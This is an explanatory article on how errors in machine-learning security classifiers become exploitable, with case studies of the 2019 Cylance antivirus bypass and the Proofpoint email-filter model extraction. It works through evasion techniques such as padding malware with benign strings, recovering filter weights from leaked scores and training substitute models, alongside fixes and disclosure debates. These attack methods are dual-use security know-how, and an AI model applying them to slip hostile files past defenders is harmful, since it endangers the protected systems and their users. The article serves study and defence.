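# How Classifier Errors in Automated Security Decisions Become Exploitable Vulnerabilities

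## How a classifier's error becomes a vulnerability

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Security products use classifiers to decide whether a file is malware, whether an email is hostile, or whether the face in front of a camera belongs to the laptop's owner. Engineers usually collect examples with known answers and use a training procedure to adjust the program until its output matches most of them, rather than writing the rules by hand. The finished program still makes mistakes. Mislabeling a dog as a cat in a photo album does little harm, but a similar mistake in a security product can let an intruder in, and intruders look for such mistakes. Biggio and Roli (2017) warn in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of research on these attacks, that machine learning can itself be the weakest link in a system's security.

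Security engineers call a type of flaw a weakness and a flaw in a particular product a vulnerability. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. MITRE's *About CWE* describes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) as a "community-developed list" of common weaknesses. A separate public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each individual vulnerability an identifier and a record so that, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), people who discuss a flaw can be confident that they mean the same one. The Common Vulnerability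 Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes CVSS scores for almost all known vulnerabilities. According to *CWE-1039*, MITRE's entry on classifiers, any misclassification can introduce a vulnerability when a product relies on the classification for security-critical decisions, and too little training data or testing may let attackers cause a misclassification deliberately.

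### From input to decision

A classifier works on features, which are properties of the input written as numbers. For a picture, the features are usually the brightness values of its pixels. For a file, they might be the presence of certain instructions or the number of times a pattern occurs. The model combines the features into a single score, which the product compares with a decision threshold.

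Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, write this down for a malware detector. A function g turns the features x into a score, and the detector labels the input malicious if g(x) is zero or more and legitimate if it is below zero. The simplest choice of g is linear:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each weight w sets how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the score, and the constant b sets the threshold. The table shows an invented scorer of this kind with five features. It blocks any file that scores 4 or more, which is the same as setting b to −4 and blocking at zero or more.

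| Feature | Weight | Ordinary installer | Hostile file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed code that conceals its contents | +3 | yes | yes |
| Starts automatically with the computer | +2 | yes | yes |
| Contacts a server with no known history | +3 | no | yes |
| Carries publisher and version details | −1 | yes | no |
| Passages of code common in harmless software | −0.5 each | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 8 |
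| Decision | | allow | block |

The negative weights help keep the product from blocking legitimate installers, many of which compress their code and start with the computer. Without the last two features, this installer would score 5 and the product would block it. Blocking a harmless file is a false alarm, and letting a hostile file through is a miss.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Blocking at 1 instead of 4 catches more malware but also blocks the installer, while blocking only at 9 lets both the installer and the hostile file through. Wherever the scores of harmless and hostile files overlap, no threshold removes both errors. Vendors tend to tolerate some misses because they scan so many harmless files. A scanner that checks a million harmless files a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand produces a thousand false alarms. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy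 of attacks on machine learning, notes that security detectors need very low rates of both errors, and that trying to meet all these demands together makes the models more susceptible to attack.

### Why the average error rate misleads

Developers usually measure a classifier's miss rate by running it on hostile examples that they kept out of training. If 2 in 100 get through, the miss rate is 2%. That number predicts future performance only if future inputs resemble the test set. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the usual performance tests cannot reliably assess security, because the classical theory assumes a stable source of data, while spammers and malware writers change their samples in response to the filter.

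Repetition alone does a lot of damage. Suppose an attacker makes many variants of one malicious file and each independently has a 2% chance of passing. The chance that all 100 variants fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

By the 35th variant, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success. The attacker needs only one, and can often identify which variant succeeded by testing them on their own copy of the product.

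Assuming independence can overstate the attacker's chances, because variants of a file share most of their features, and a detector that relies on something the attacker cannot change may catch all 100. The calculation also treats the variants as blind guesses, which understates the chances of an attacker who learns something from each result and uses it to guide the next attempt. NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to the model, even when the attacker knows nothing about how it works.

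A classifier can withstand random noise and still fail when someone searches for inputs it will get wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained several models to read handwritten digits, including a network that misread 1.54% of its test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, caused no errors on that network's training images. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest distortion of each image that would change the answer. The network misread every image distorted this way, although the distortions averaged 0.065, less than the noise. The researchers described these inputs as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds, which is why an ordinary test set gives little warning of them.

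They also coined the term "adversarial example," which refers to an input that someone has deliberately altered or built so that a model misclassifies it. Using one against a deployed classifier is called evasion, whereas poisoning is tampering with the training data. Since accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of resistance to evasion, Biggio and Roli recommend measuring how accuracy falls as simulated attacks grow stronger. In their hypothetical comparison of two classifiers, the one that is more accurate under normal conditions loses its lead once the attack begins.

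### Harmless features that outweigh hostile ones

The invented scorer also has a pocket of files it misclassifies, which can be found with simple arithmetic. The hostile file scores 8. If its maker adds publisher details (−1) and eight passages of code common in harmless software (−4), the total drops to 3 and the product allows the file. The file still has all three suspicious features, and the program does what it did before.

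Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch this version, but adding two more harmless passages would bring the score down to 2. Biggio and colleagues observe more generally that a small adjustment of the threshold easily stops a sample that has only just crossed it, so a sensible attacker aims well past it. Removing the negative weights would stop this attack but bring back the false alarm on the installer. Subtracting at most 3 points for familiar code works better here, because the padded file scores 4 and stays blocked, while the installer still passes at 1. The attacker would then have to remove one of the suspicious features, which might stop the malware from doing what it was meant to do.

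Two decades ago, spammers evaded filters by misspelling words the filters associated with spam and adding "good words" typical of legitimate mail, as Biggio and Roli recount. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of this kind could defeat linear filters while leaving the message readable. Attackers have less freedom to change malware than prose, because the file has to keep working. Yet Biggio and colleagues found the PDF malware detectors they studied easy to evade, even though an attacker could add content to a document but could not feasibly remove any.

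### How many small changes add up

Padding a file is a large change, even if nobody looks at it, but the change to an adversarial image can be too small to see, which puzzled researchers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that begins with the linear score.

Let e be the most by which the attacker may change any single input. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by e and lowers every input that has a negative weight by e. Every change then moves the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

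e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n,

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs. Reversing all the signs pushes the score down by the same amount.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, since each pixel has three colour values. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and e is 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, or about 3% of the full range. Each input then moves the score by about 0.0003 on average, and all 3,072 together move it by about 0.96. That is enough to push a picture with a score of 0.9 below a threshold of zero, so the classifier gets it wrong.

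Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have equal magnitude and each change is equally likely to be up or down, the typical shift is e × m × √n, or about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the aimed shift. This largely explains why noise had so little effect on the digit readers. The aimed shift also grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same. At the same mean weight, a picture with four times as many inputs allows a shift of about 3.9, although training a larger model may well produce smaller weights.

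Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered by the rule, with e at a quarter of the pixel range. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Deep neural networks have no single list of weights from input to score, so the researchers calculated how the network's error would respond to a slight change in each input and used those values in place of the weights. With the same e, one deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Changing a photograph by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network.

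The argument is exact for a linear scorer but disputed for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly near an input, and found that the step from an original picture to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces. The attack method evidently works, but networks being "too linear" may not be the reason. Theorists are still studying the subject. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, deals with convolutional networks, which are widely used on images.

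That paper credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the phenomenon, and researchers usually cite them and Goodfellow and colleagues for its origin. This is fair for imperceptible changes to the inputs of deep networks, but evasion in general is older, as the spam filters show. NIST traces early instances to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. NIST also credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering how to search for adversarial examples by following the slope of the score, independently of Szegedy and colleagues and in the same year, 2013.

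### What the attacker has to know

The calculation above requires the model's weights. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box". An attacker who can see the product's score learns whether each small change helped, even while the file is still blocked. Attacks usually take more queries when the product reveals only "allow" or "block", because the attacker has to trace the boundary between the two by trial and error.

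An attacker can also train a substitute model on the target's observed outputs and use it to plan the attack. This method depends on different models making the same mistakes, which they do to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against each of six models and tested them on the other five, where error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rates came from pairs of linear models, and the attack did not cause all of the errors, since the weakest model also misread a fifth of ordinary digits. The errors also partly carried over between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images.

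Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for, can guess what kinds of examples it was trained on, and must have some idea which file changes could affect the features it uses.

### When an error becomes a vulnerability

Every classifier makes errors, but attackers can't exploit most of them. An error becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can influence the input, the decision protects something, and no later check catches the mistake.

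Security classifiers have to process input that attackers can influence. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, observed in a 2020 note on machine learning that cybersecurity tools face adversarial input as part of their designed task. A malware scanner, for example, has to examine files that strangers made. A classifier that checks parts on a closed production line may have just as high an error rate, but an outsider cannot choose what goes in front of its camera.

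According to CERT/CC, the impact of a misclassification varies widely with the model's purpose and the system around it. Face recognition that sorts holiday pictures does not protect anything, but the identity service ID.me used it to check people who claimed unemployment benefits from US states. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, including some that used masks, deepfakes or other people's photographs.

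A second control after the classifier can make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If it stops nine out of ten of the files that the classifier lets through, the chance that any one variant succeeds falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of 100 variants succeeds falls from 87% to about 18%. These figures hold only if the second control fails for different reasons than the classifier. Another classifier trained on similar examples may well miss the same files, as the experiments with substitute models suggest.

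A human reviewer is a more independent check, provided the doubtful cases reach one. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, most of them made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. This arrangement catches attacks that leave the model uncertain, but many attacks produce confident errors. Goodfellow and colleagues' deep network had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers when it misclassified altered digits, so a rule that forwards only uncertain cases would have sent almost none of them to an analyst.

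## Cylance antivirus, 2019: malware passed as harmless after text was appended

Cylance, a security company that BlackBerry had recently bought for $1.4 billion, sold an antivirus product that relied mainly on machine learning. Traditional antivirus software compares each file with signatures, or patterns taken from known malware, so its vendors have to send out updates constantly. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, explained in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that the company retrained its model only about every six months.

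In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, showed that Cylance's model classified most malicious programs as harmless once they had added text from a video game to the end of the file. They described the research in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) and noted there that they were not AI experts. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the work, including the write-up, took about a week.

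### How the product scored a file

CylancePROTECT ran on customers' own computers, so anyone with the product also had the model. Skylight could study the software and score as many files as it liked, which made this close to a white-box attack.

The product began by measuring properties of a program file, such as its date stamp, the number of sections in it and the pieces of text it contained. It converted these into 7,000 features. Permeh told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million, but Skylight supposed that Cylance had started with a much larger set and kept the most informative ones, which would account for the difference. Three tables of weights, A, B and C, then reduced the features x to a single score:

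score = f(C · f(B · f(A · x)))

The first multiplication turns 7,000 numbers into 256, the second produces another 256, and the third leaves one. The function f squeezes its input into a fixed range, so this model, unlike the invented scorer in the previous section, is not linear. A group of heavily weighted features can still dominate the result. The scale also runs in the opposite direction to that scorer's, from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

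Many of the properties are hard to change without rebuilding the program, but text is easy to add. The product checked every piece of text in a file against a large table, and each match changed some of the features. Adding harmless text could therefore raise the score while leaving the malicious code in place. The code still ran because Windows ignores bytes after the end of the program, as Ponte, Gibert and colleagues explain in *EXE-Bench* (2026), but Cylance's classifier counted those bytes. Skylight ran altered files on virtual machines protected by the product and reported that no part of it stopped them.

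### Where the bias came from

Skylight chose the game because the product also had a list of exceptions to the model's scores. Each of its few dozen entries was a point in feature space, and if a file lay close enough to one, that entry's verdict overrode the model's score. One entry was named after a well-known online game.

Skylight considered disguising malware as one of the programs on the exception list, but gave up the idea because similarity to a listed program depended on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. The failure was instead in the main model, which treated the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

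Cylance's reasons for adding exceptions are partly inferred. Skylight wrote that it could "only speculate", and suggested that the model had been making errors that the developers needed to remove quickly. A Cylance patent, *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wolff and Wallace, 2019), supports this. It describes a boundary between malicious and harmless files, and regions on the malicious side where the system still counts files as harmless. Each region is drawn around a cluster that contains no known malware, and is shrunk if it grows too wide. The patent does not prove that Cylance shipped this design, but Skylight also found the name "centroid" in the product. CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), likewise refers to "uncommon model design choices" that gave the product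 an allow-list function.

Vendors have good reason to want such exceptions. Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, studied 58 harmless Office documents that a commercial detector had flagged through several versions of its model. Most came from two financial tools that customers considered critical to their business. The model's scores for these documents ranged from near 0% to near 100%, so a threshold high enough to clear them all would have let through almost everything else. The usual remedy is to exempt each file individually, but Raff and colleagues call such allow-lists inefficient and at times dangerous.

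Skylight guessed that Cylance had first put the game on an allow-list and later retrained the model to classify it correctly without the list, and that this retraining had taught the model to rely on the game's text. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reported as fact that the allow-list had caused the bias, but Cylance never publicly confirmed this. Permeh conceded only that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of attributes found in good files. Ordinary training on harmless programs could have had that effect without any allow-list. Skylight later found that many other games worked just as well, which also suggests a broader bias than one entry would explain, unless Cylance had listed those games too.

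Skylight's guess is plausible, because correcting one false alarm can change the scores of other files. Take a linear scorer in which a high score means malicious and each feature is either present or absent. Suppose it blocks a game that has n features, and the game's score has to fall by d before the product will allow it. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the weights, takes d/n off the weight of each feature the game has. Any other file that shares s of those features then gets a discount of

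d × s/n.

If 90 of the game's 100 features are pieces of text, malware that includes the same text receives 90% of the correction meant for the game. Raff and colleagues propose this kind of correction, applied to the last layer of a neural network, as an alternative to allow-lists. It reduced false alarms by a factor of 23 on average in their tests, but they did not study deliberate attacks. Fully retraining a model changes it less predictably, and one small correction would hardly move a file from one end of Cylance's scale to the other.

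### How many files got through

The score of one sample, a widely used hacking tool with a single byte changed, rose from −852 to +999. The score of the 2017 WannaCry ransomware rose less, from −1,000 to 545, according to Vice. Skylight then tried the method on the Center for Internet Security's top ten malware programs for May 2019 and reported success with all ten. For a set of 384 malicious files, published success rates range from "over 83%" to "almost 90%".

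The reported success rates probably differ because there were two rounds of testing. Skylight's post gives 88.54%, or 340 of the 384 files, with an average score of 750, after adding the text more than once. Vice reported about 84% and an average score equivalent to 630, up from −920 before the change. Those figures seem to come from adding the text once, as does the "over 83%" in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. SC Media's "almost 90 percent" is the higher result rounded up, and CERT/CC's approximately 85% is probably the lower one, also rounded.

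CERT/CC reported that Cylance's own tests gave a success rate of 50%, but did not describe the files or the alterations, so the two sides may have measured different things. CERT/CC thought the difference mattered little because finding a version that passed would take little effort at either rate.

Cylance also objected to Skylight's phrase "universal bypass". In its statement of 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said the method could bypass one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The objection is literally correct, since 44 of the 384 files stayed blocked even after repeated additions. But the other components apparently did not stop the files that Skylight ran. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the machine-learning model took precedence. Ashkenazy blamed the failure on the lack of a second check on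 the model's verdict.

### The fix and its limits

Cylance added controls to the part of the product that extracts features, so that manipulated features would not affect the score. It adjusted the model to detect when certain features become "proportionally overweight", which resembles the cap on points for familiar code in the invented scorer. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company fixed the scoring in its cloud service first and promised an update for customers' computers within days. By the end of July it had told CERT/CC that the vulnerability was "fully remediated".

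CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the text Skylight had used from working and to make similar attacks harder to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It reasoned by analogy with similar neural networks that researchers had deceived in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder.

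The winner of a malware-evasion competition held the same year at the DEF CON security conference got every sample past the competing models by adding text, according to CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack*. Cylance's unusual exception list may have made its model easier to fool, but other malware models had the same weakness without such a list.

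Cylance then asked SE Labs, a testing company, to check the fix. SE Labs altered several types of common malware, using Skylight's technique and some others, and the updated product detected every variation, according to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). This is good evidence that the original attack no longer worked on CylancePROTECT, the business edition, but weaker evidence against CERT/CC's prediction about attackers who study the new model and look for other features to exploit. In September Skylight added that the bypass still worked on the home edition and said it had been unable to check the business edition. If Skylight was right, "fully remediated" did not apply to all of Cylance's customers.

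A complete repair is much harder. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that, in principle, anything in a file that does not directly indicate malware must have so little influence that no amount of it can change the verdict to harmless. Raff and colleagues note that existing defences of this type reduce accuracy, much as removing the negative weights from the invented scorer would bring back its false alarm. Ashkenazy said Cylance's bias towards games was "there for a reason" and doubted that the company could remove it without causing more false alarms. Cylance gave no false-alarm rates in its statements on the fix, so outsiders cannot tell how the fix affected them.

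CERT/CC advised customers to install the patch and also to check files elsewhere, such as on the email server or at the web proxy that handles downloads. It told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and Skylight gave similar advice. Developers who follow it give up part of what made Cylance's product attractive, because signatures and rules need frequent updates.

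### The dispute over disclosure

Skylight published on Thursday 18 July without contacting Cylance, although researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and publish once a fix is ready. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability", and that they were targeting the idea of relying on AI alone and had used Cylance only as a test subject. They initially withheld the game's name and later gave Cylance the technical details it needed for a fix.

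Cylance initially said it was investigating whether the finding was valid or came from a misconfigured product, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*. It confirmed the problem the same Thursday. On Sunday 21 July it announced its fix and asked researchers to contact the company directly in future. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the publication "completely irresponsible".

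The speed of the repair supports the critics. Cylance fixed its cloud scoring in three days, so even a week's notice would have spared customers much of the exposure, although the publicity may have sped up the work. Skylight's release in September of the details it had withheld is harder to defend, because by its own account the home edition was still vulnerable to the attack.

CERT/CC treated the flaw as a vulnerability and published a note about it on 1 August, without a CVE number. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed users to the note the next day in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

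### Malware evasion in 2026

Attackers can still get malware past commercial products. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports evasion rates from 20.0% to 87.8% against seven commercial endpoint products, with 90 runs for each, and from 18.9% to 83.3% in a retest a month later. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted malware altered by automatic generators, but certain other engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus engines, let many of the samples through. The two studies used different attacks, so a product can do well in one and badly in the other.

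Commercial vendors rarely reveal how their models work, which makes it hard to know why one resists better than another. Ponte and colleagues avoided this problem by training 30 detectors themselves on the same data. They attacked each one with increasing force, from changes of a few bytes to the insertion of whole megabytes of content, and summarised the results as the area under a curve:

R = ∫ DR(ε) dε

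DR(ε) is the share of altered malware that the detector still catches when the attacker may insert or replace up to ε bytes. R is scaled from 0 (no detection at any attack strength) to 1 (full detection at every attack strength).

Some of the 30 detectors have a mathematical guarantee that small changes to a file won't change the result. One type cuts a file into pieces of fixed size, classifies each piece separately and takes a majority vote. If eight pieces are classified as malicious and two as harmless, adding five harmless pieces cannot change the result, but adding seven can. The guarantee therefore covers only a limited amount of added content, and attackers can add a lot.

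Detectors that used features designed by experts withstood attacks and changes in malware over the years better than most of the deep networks that learned directly from a file's raw bytes. Expert design does not by itself protect a detector, since Cylance's engineers had also chosen what their product measured. The features Ponte and colleagues used include statistics about the text in a file, whereas Cylance's product looked up individual pieces of text, which Skylight could copy from a game.

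## Proofpoint email filter, 2019: a copy of the model built from leaked scores

Skylight could reverse-engineer Cylance's model because the product ran on machines Skylight controlled. Companies usually filter email on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, so an attacker can only send messages and see what comes back. In 2019 Nick Landers and Will Pearce, of the consulting firm Silent Break Security, showed that this limited access can be enough to copy a model. Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter, wrote its scores into the messages it checked, and they used those scores to train their copy.

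At the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September 2019, Landers and Pearce gave a talk, *42*, on how red teams, which companies hire to attack them as a test, could use machine learning. The accompanying code, Proof Pudding, attacks Proofpoint's scoring by "stealing scored datasets" and building a "copy-cat model" (Pearce and Landers, 2019, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*). The flaw received the identifier CVE-2019-20634 in March 2020.

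### From email headers to a substitute model

Every email has headers, lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint's filter added a header containing several scores, which let customers see the filter's results in their other systems. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers noticed the scores and sent many emails through the filter to collect more. Senders don't normally see a header added by the recipient's filter, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that a customer's mail server could send it back in a bounce message, the automatic notice that an address does not exist.

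Each training example paired an email with a score from Proofpoint's filter. According to MITRE's case study, which PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reprints, the researchers chose one of several available scores, "mlxlogscore", because it was related to the filter's spam and phishing scores. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from a "bag of words", which records the words in an email but not their order.

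This network was a substitute model that the researchers could test as often as they liked without Proofpoint noticing. They searched it for content that raised or lowered the score, then used what they learned to write malicious emails for the real filter. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) describes a similar general pattern, in which attackers who steal a model usually want to use it for evasion.

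### Why a score reveals more than a verdict

Take an invented filter that adds up points for the words in an email and delivers anything that scores 500 or more. One email scores 412. The same email with one extra word scores 447. Everything the two emails have in common cancels out, so the weight of the extra word is

w = 447 − 412 = 35.

The attacker has measured the word's weight from two emails, even though the filter blocked both. Without the scores, the attacker would have learned almost nothing about the word from the emails.

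An attacker can also recover the weights without matched pairs. If a linear filter has n word weights and a constant, each scored email gives one equation in n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 sufficiently varied emails determine them all. For a vocabulary of 5,000 words, that is 5,001 emails. In real filters, the effect of a word may depend on the words around it. A neural network trained on many scored emails can capture some of these interactions, but if its input is a bag of words, it misses any that depend on word order.

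An attacker can still measure the word's weight from verdicts alone, but it takes more emails. Suppose a harmless phrase adds 1 point each time it appears. The first email needs 88 copies of the phrase before the filter delivers it, and the second needs 53, which again gives a difference of 35. Finding each count by repeatedly halving the range from 1 to 128 takes seven verdicts, so the attacker sends 14 emails instead of 2.

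Pearce and Severi (2021), in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, rank model outputs by their value to an attacker. A label alone is "good", a label with its score is "better", and scores for every class are "best".

The copy does not have to be very accurate. Suppose all words have weights of equal size, and the copy correctly predicts whether a word raises or lowers the real score with probability p. If the attacker adds n words that the copy recommends, about pn of them help and (1 − p)n do harm. The net gain is

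(2p − 1) × n

words' worth of points. A copy that is right 80% of the time therefore achieves 60% of what perfect knowledge would, and the attacker can make up the difference by adding more words. A copy that is right only half the time is useless.

### How well the copy worked

MITRE's case study reports that the researchers' malicious emails received preferable scores from the real filter and bypassed it. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also describes the emails as undetected. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) more cautiously describes emails that receive preferable scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". A better score gets an email delivered only if the score crosses the filter's threshold.

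These three accounts are reasonable evidence that the method worked on the live filter at least some of the time, but none of them gives a success rate, the number of emails collected or the accuracy of the copy.

### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection but rated its severity as low. MLX, the engine that the researchers had copied, detects only spam, and the product does not use its scores to block viruses or malware. Proofpoint added that "mlxlogscore" is an interim score that the product does not use directly even to block spam. Customers commonly combine MLX with a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service (SCSS), which updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint argued that nobody could copy SCSS by collecting a batch of scores. It also said that the flaw did not affect its other products,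 including Targeted Attack Protection.

According to Proofpoint, the attack depended on three assumptions:

| What the attack assumes | Proofpoint's answer |
| --- | --- |
| The spam rules stay the same | Proofpoint updates them every five minutes |
| The customer's mail server sends bounce messages for invalid addresses | The recommended settings prevent this |
| MLX is the customer's only form of spam detection | The vast majority of customers also use SCSS |

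Scoring each recipient separately would probably hinder an attacker most. Results from one mailbox would be less useful for predicting results in another, and a copy of the model would become outdated as the original changed. But Proofpoint gave no test results to support its claim about SCSS, and some customers evidently still relied on MLX without it.

The five-minute updates are less reassuring because Proofpoint was referring to its spam rules and did not give a retraining schedule for MLX. A new rule can stop a campaign that Proofpoint has already seen, but the copy helps an attacker predict how MLX will score an unsent email. An attacker who can still collect scores can also retrain the copy.

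The score's interim status also matters little. The researchers chose it because it was related to the filter's other scores, and an interim score can influence a decision without settling it. The restriction to spam limits the harm, since an infected attachment would still have to get past the malware engines. But a phishing email may contain only text and a link, and Proofpoint did not discuss phishing in its reply.

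Proofpoint's objections make the attack look less dangerous for most customers, but they don't refute it. In its severity rating, the company itself marked the finding as confirmed and the exploit as functional. It also kept working on the wider problem. In 2022–23 a student team improved Proofpoint's tools for testing how malicious text can evade its models while staying readable to people, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Developing Tools for Testing Adversarial Attacks Against Natural Language Classifiers* (2023). The students also studied attacks that switch between languages.

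### The mitigations

Proofpoint offered two mitigations, both changes to a customer's settings. It recommended Recipient Verification, which stops email to invalid addresses before it reaches the customer's mail server, so that the server doesn't send the scores back in a bounce message. Customers could also optionally stop the product from adding the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. It also offered customers a free check of their configuration.

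Neither step changes the model, and Proofpoint described the fix as temporary in its severity rating. The CVE record covers versions up to 8 September 2019. That date probably reflects the talk, given one day earlier, rather than a fix to the product, since Proofpoint still described all versions as affected after the record appeared in March 2020.

Recipient Verification blocks only one way scores can leak. Anyone with a mailbox behind the filter, including an intruder who had taken over an employee's account, could still read the header in the email they received. Removing the header prevents this too, but the customer's other systems can then no longer use the scores. Pearce and Severi still listed Proofpoint's headers in 2021 as a place to look for model outputs, so some customers had probably kept them.

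### What hiding the scores achieves

Hiding scores is attractive because it costs so little. The usual alternative is to make the model itself harder to fool, at some cost in accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, estimate when that is worthwhile. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the more robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models break even when

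z = A × p,

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can afford to lose only 0.95 percentage points. Raff, Benaroch and Farris conclude that most companies would do better to change the system around the model. A spam filter may be an exception, because it faces so many attacks: if they made up 10% of its email, the robust model could lose 9.5 points. Removing a header loses no accuracy, by Proofpoint's account, so it makes sense even if attacks are rare.

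A vendor that wants to keep some of the information could round the scores, but an attacker could still estimate a word's weight. Suppose the invented filter reports only the hundreds, so that 412 and 447 both appear as 400. That pair of emails no longer reveals the 35-point word. But if the attacker sends many emails with and without the word, and their original scores are spread evenly, the word will push about 35% of them into the next band. A hundred such pairs would give an estimate of the word's weight with a standard error of about 5 points. Rounding therefore raises the number of emails needed from 2 to 200, which a spammer can still send easily.

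Removing the scores doesn't prevent attacks, because some work with only the filter's verdicts. Pearce and Severi list HopSkipJump, a published method that needs only the model's final label. NIST's typical figure of fewer than 1,000 queries may be too low for an email filter, because a sender often can't tell whether an email reached the inbox or the spam folder. An attacker with a mailbox behind the same filter can check, although SCSS would make the result less useful for attacking anyone else.

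More queries also give the defender more chances to notice. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that researchers routinely allow attackers unlimited access to a model and ignore how conspicuous the probing would be. They found that the probing in existing attacks stood out from ordinary use, and that simple detection methods could stop the attacks before they began, although these methods may not suit every application. This is a good argument for both hiding the scores of a filter like Proofpoint's and monitoring for unusual senders. The defender has to act while the attacker is still collecting results, because the attacker builds the substitute model where the defender can't see it.

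Training a substitute does not require scores either. MITRE describes an attack on a Kaspersky antimalware product that sends a file's features to a classifier in the cloud. The researchers scanned harmless and malicious files with the product and used its predictions as labels to train a substitute. They then altered malware until it evaded the substitute, and most of the altered files also evaded the real classifier. They had learned which features the classifier used from the part of the product on the user's computer, so they knew more than an outsider would normally know about an email filter.

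Some attackers can build a model without the target's outputs. In another of MITRE's cases, a team trained a model on public data and used it to design a printed pattern that caused a commercial face-identification service to misidentify people. The team queried the service to find out which people it could recognise, but did not train its model on the answers. Another team used the publicly available version of a model to produce an altered image that the target also misclassified. Hiding the target's scores would have done little to stop either attack.

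## Windows Hello, 2025: face login opened by an infrared screen

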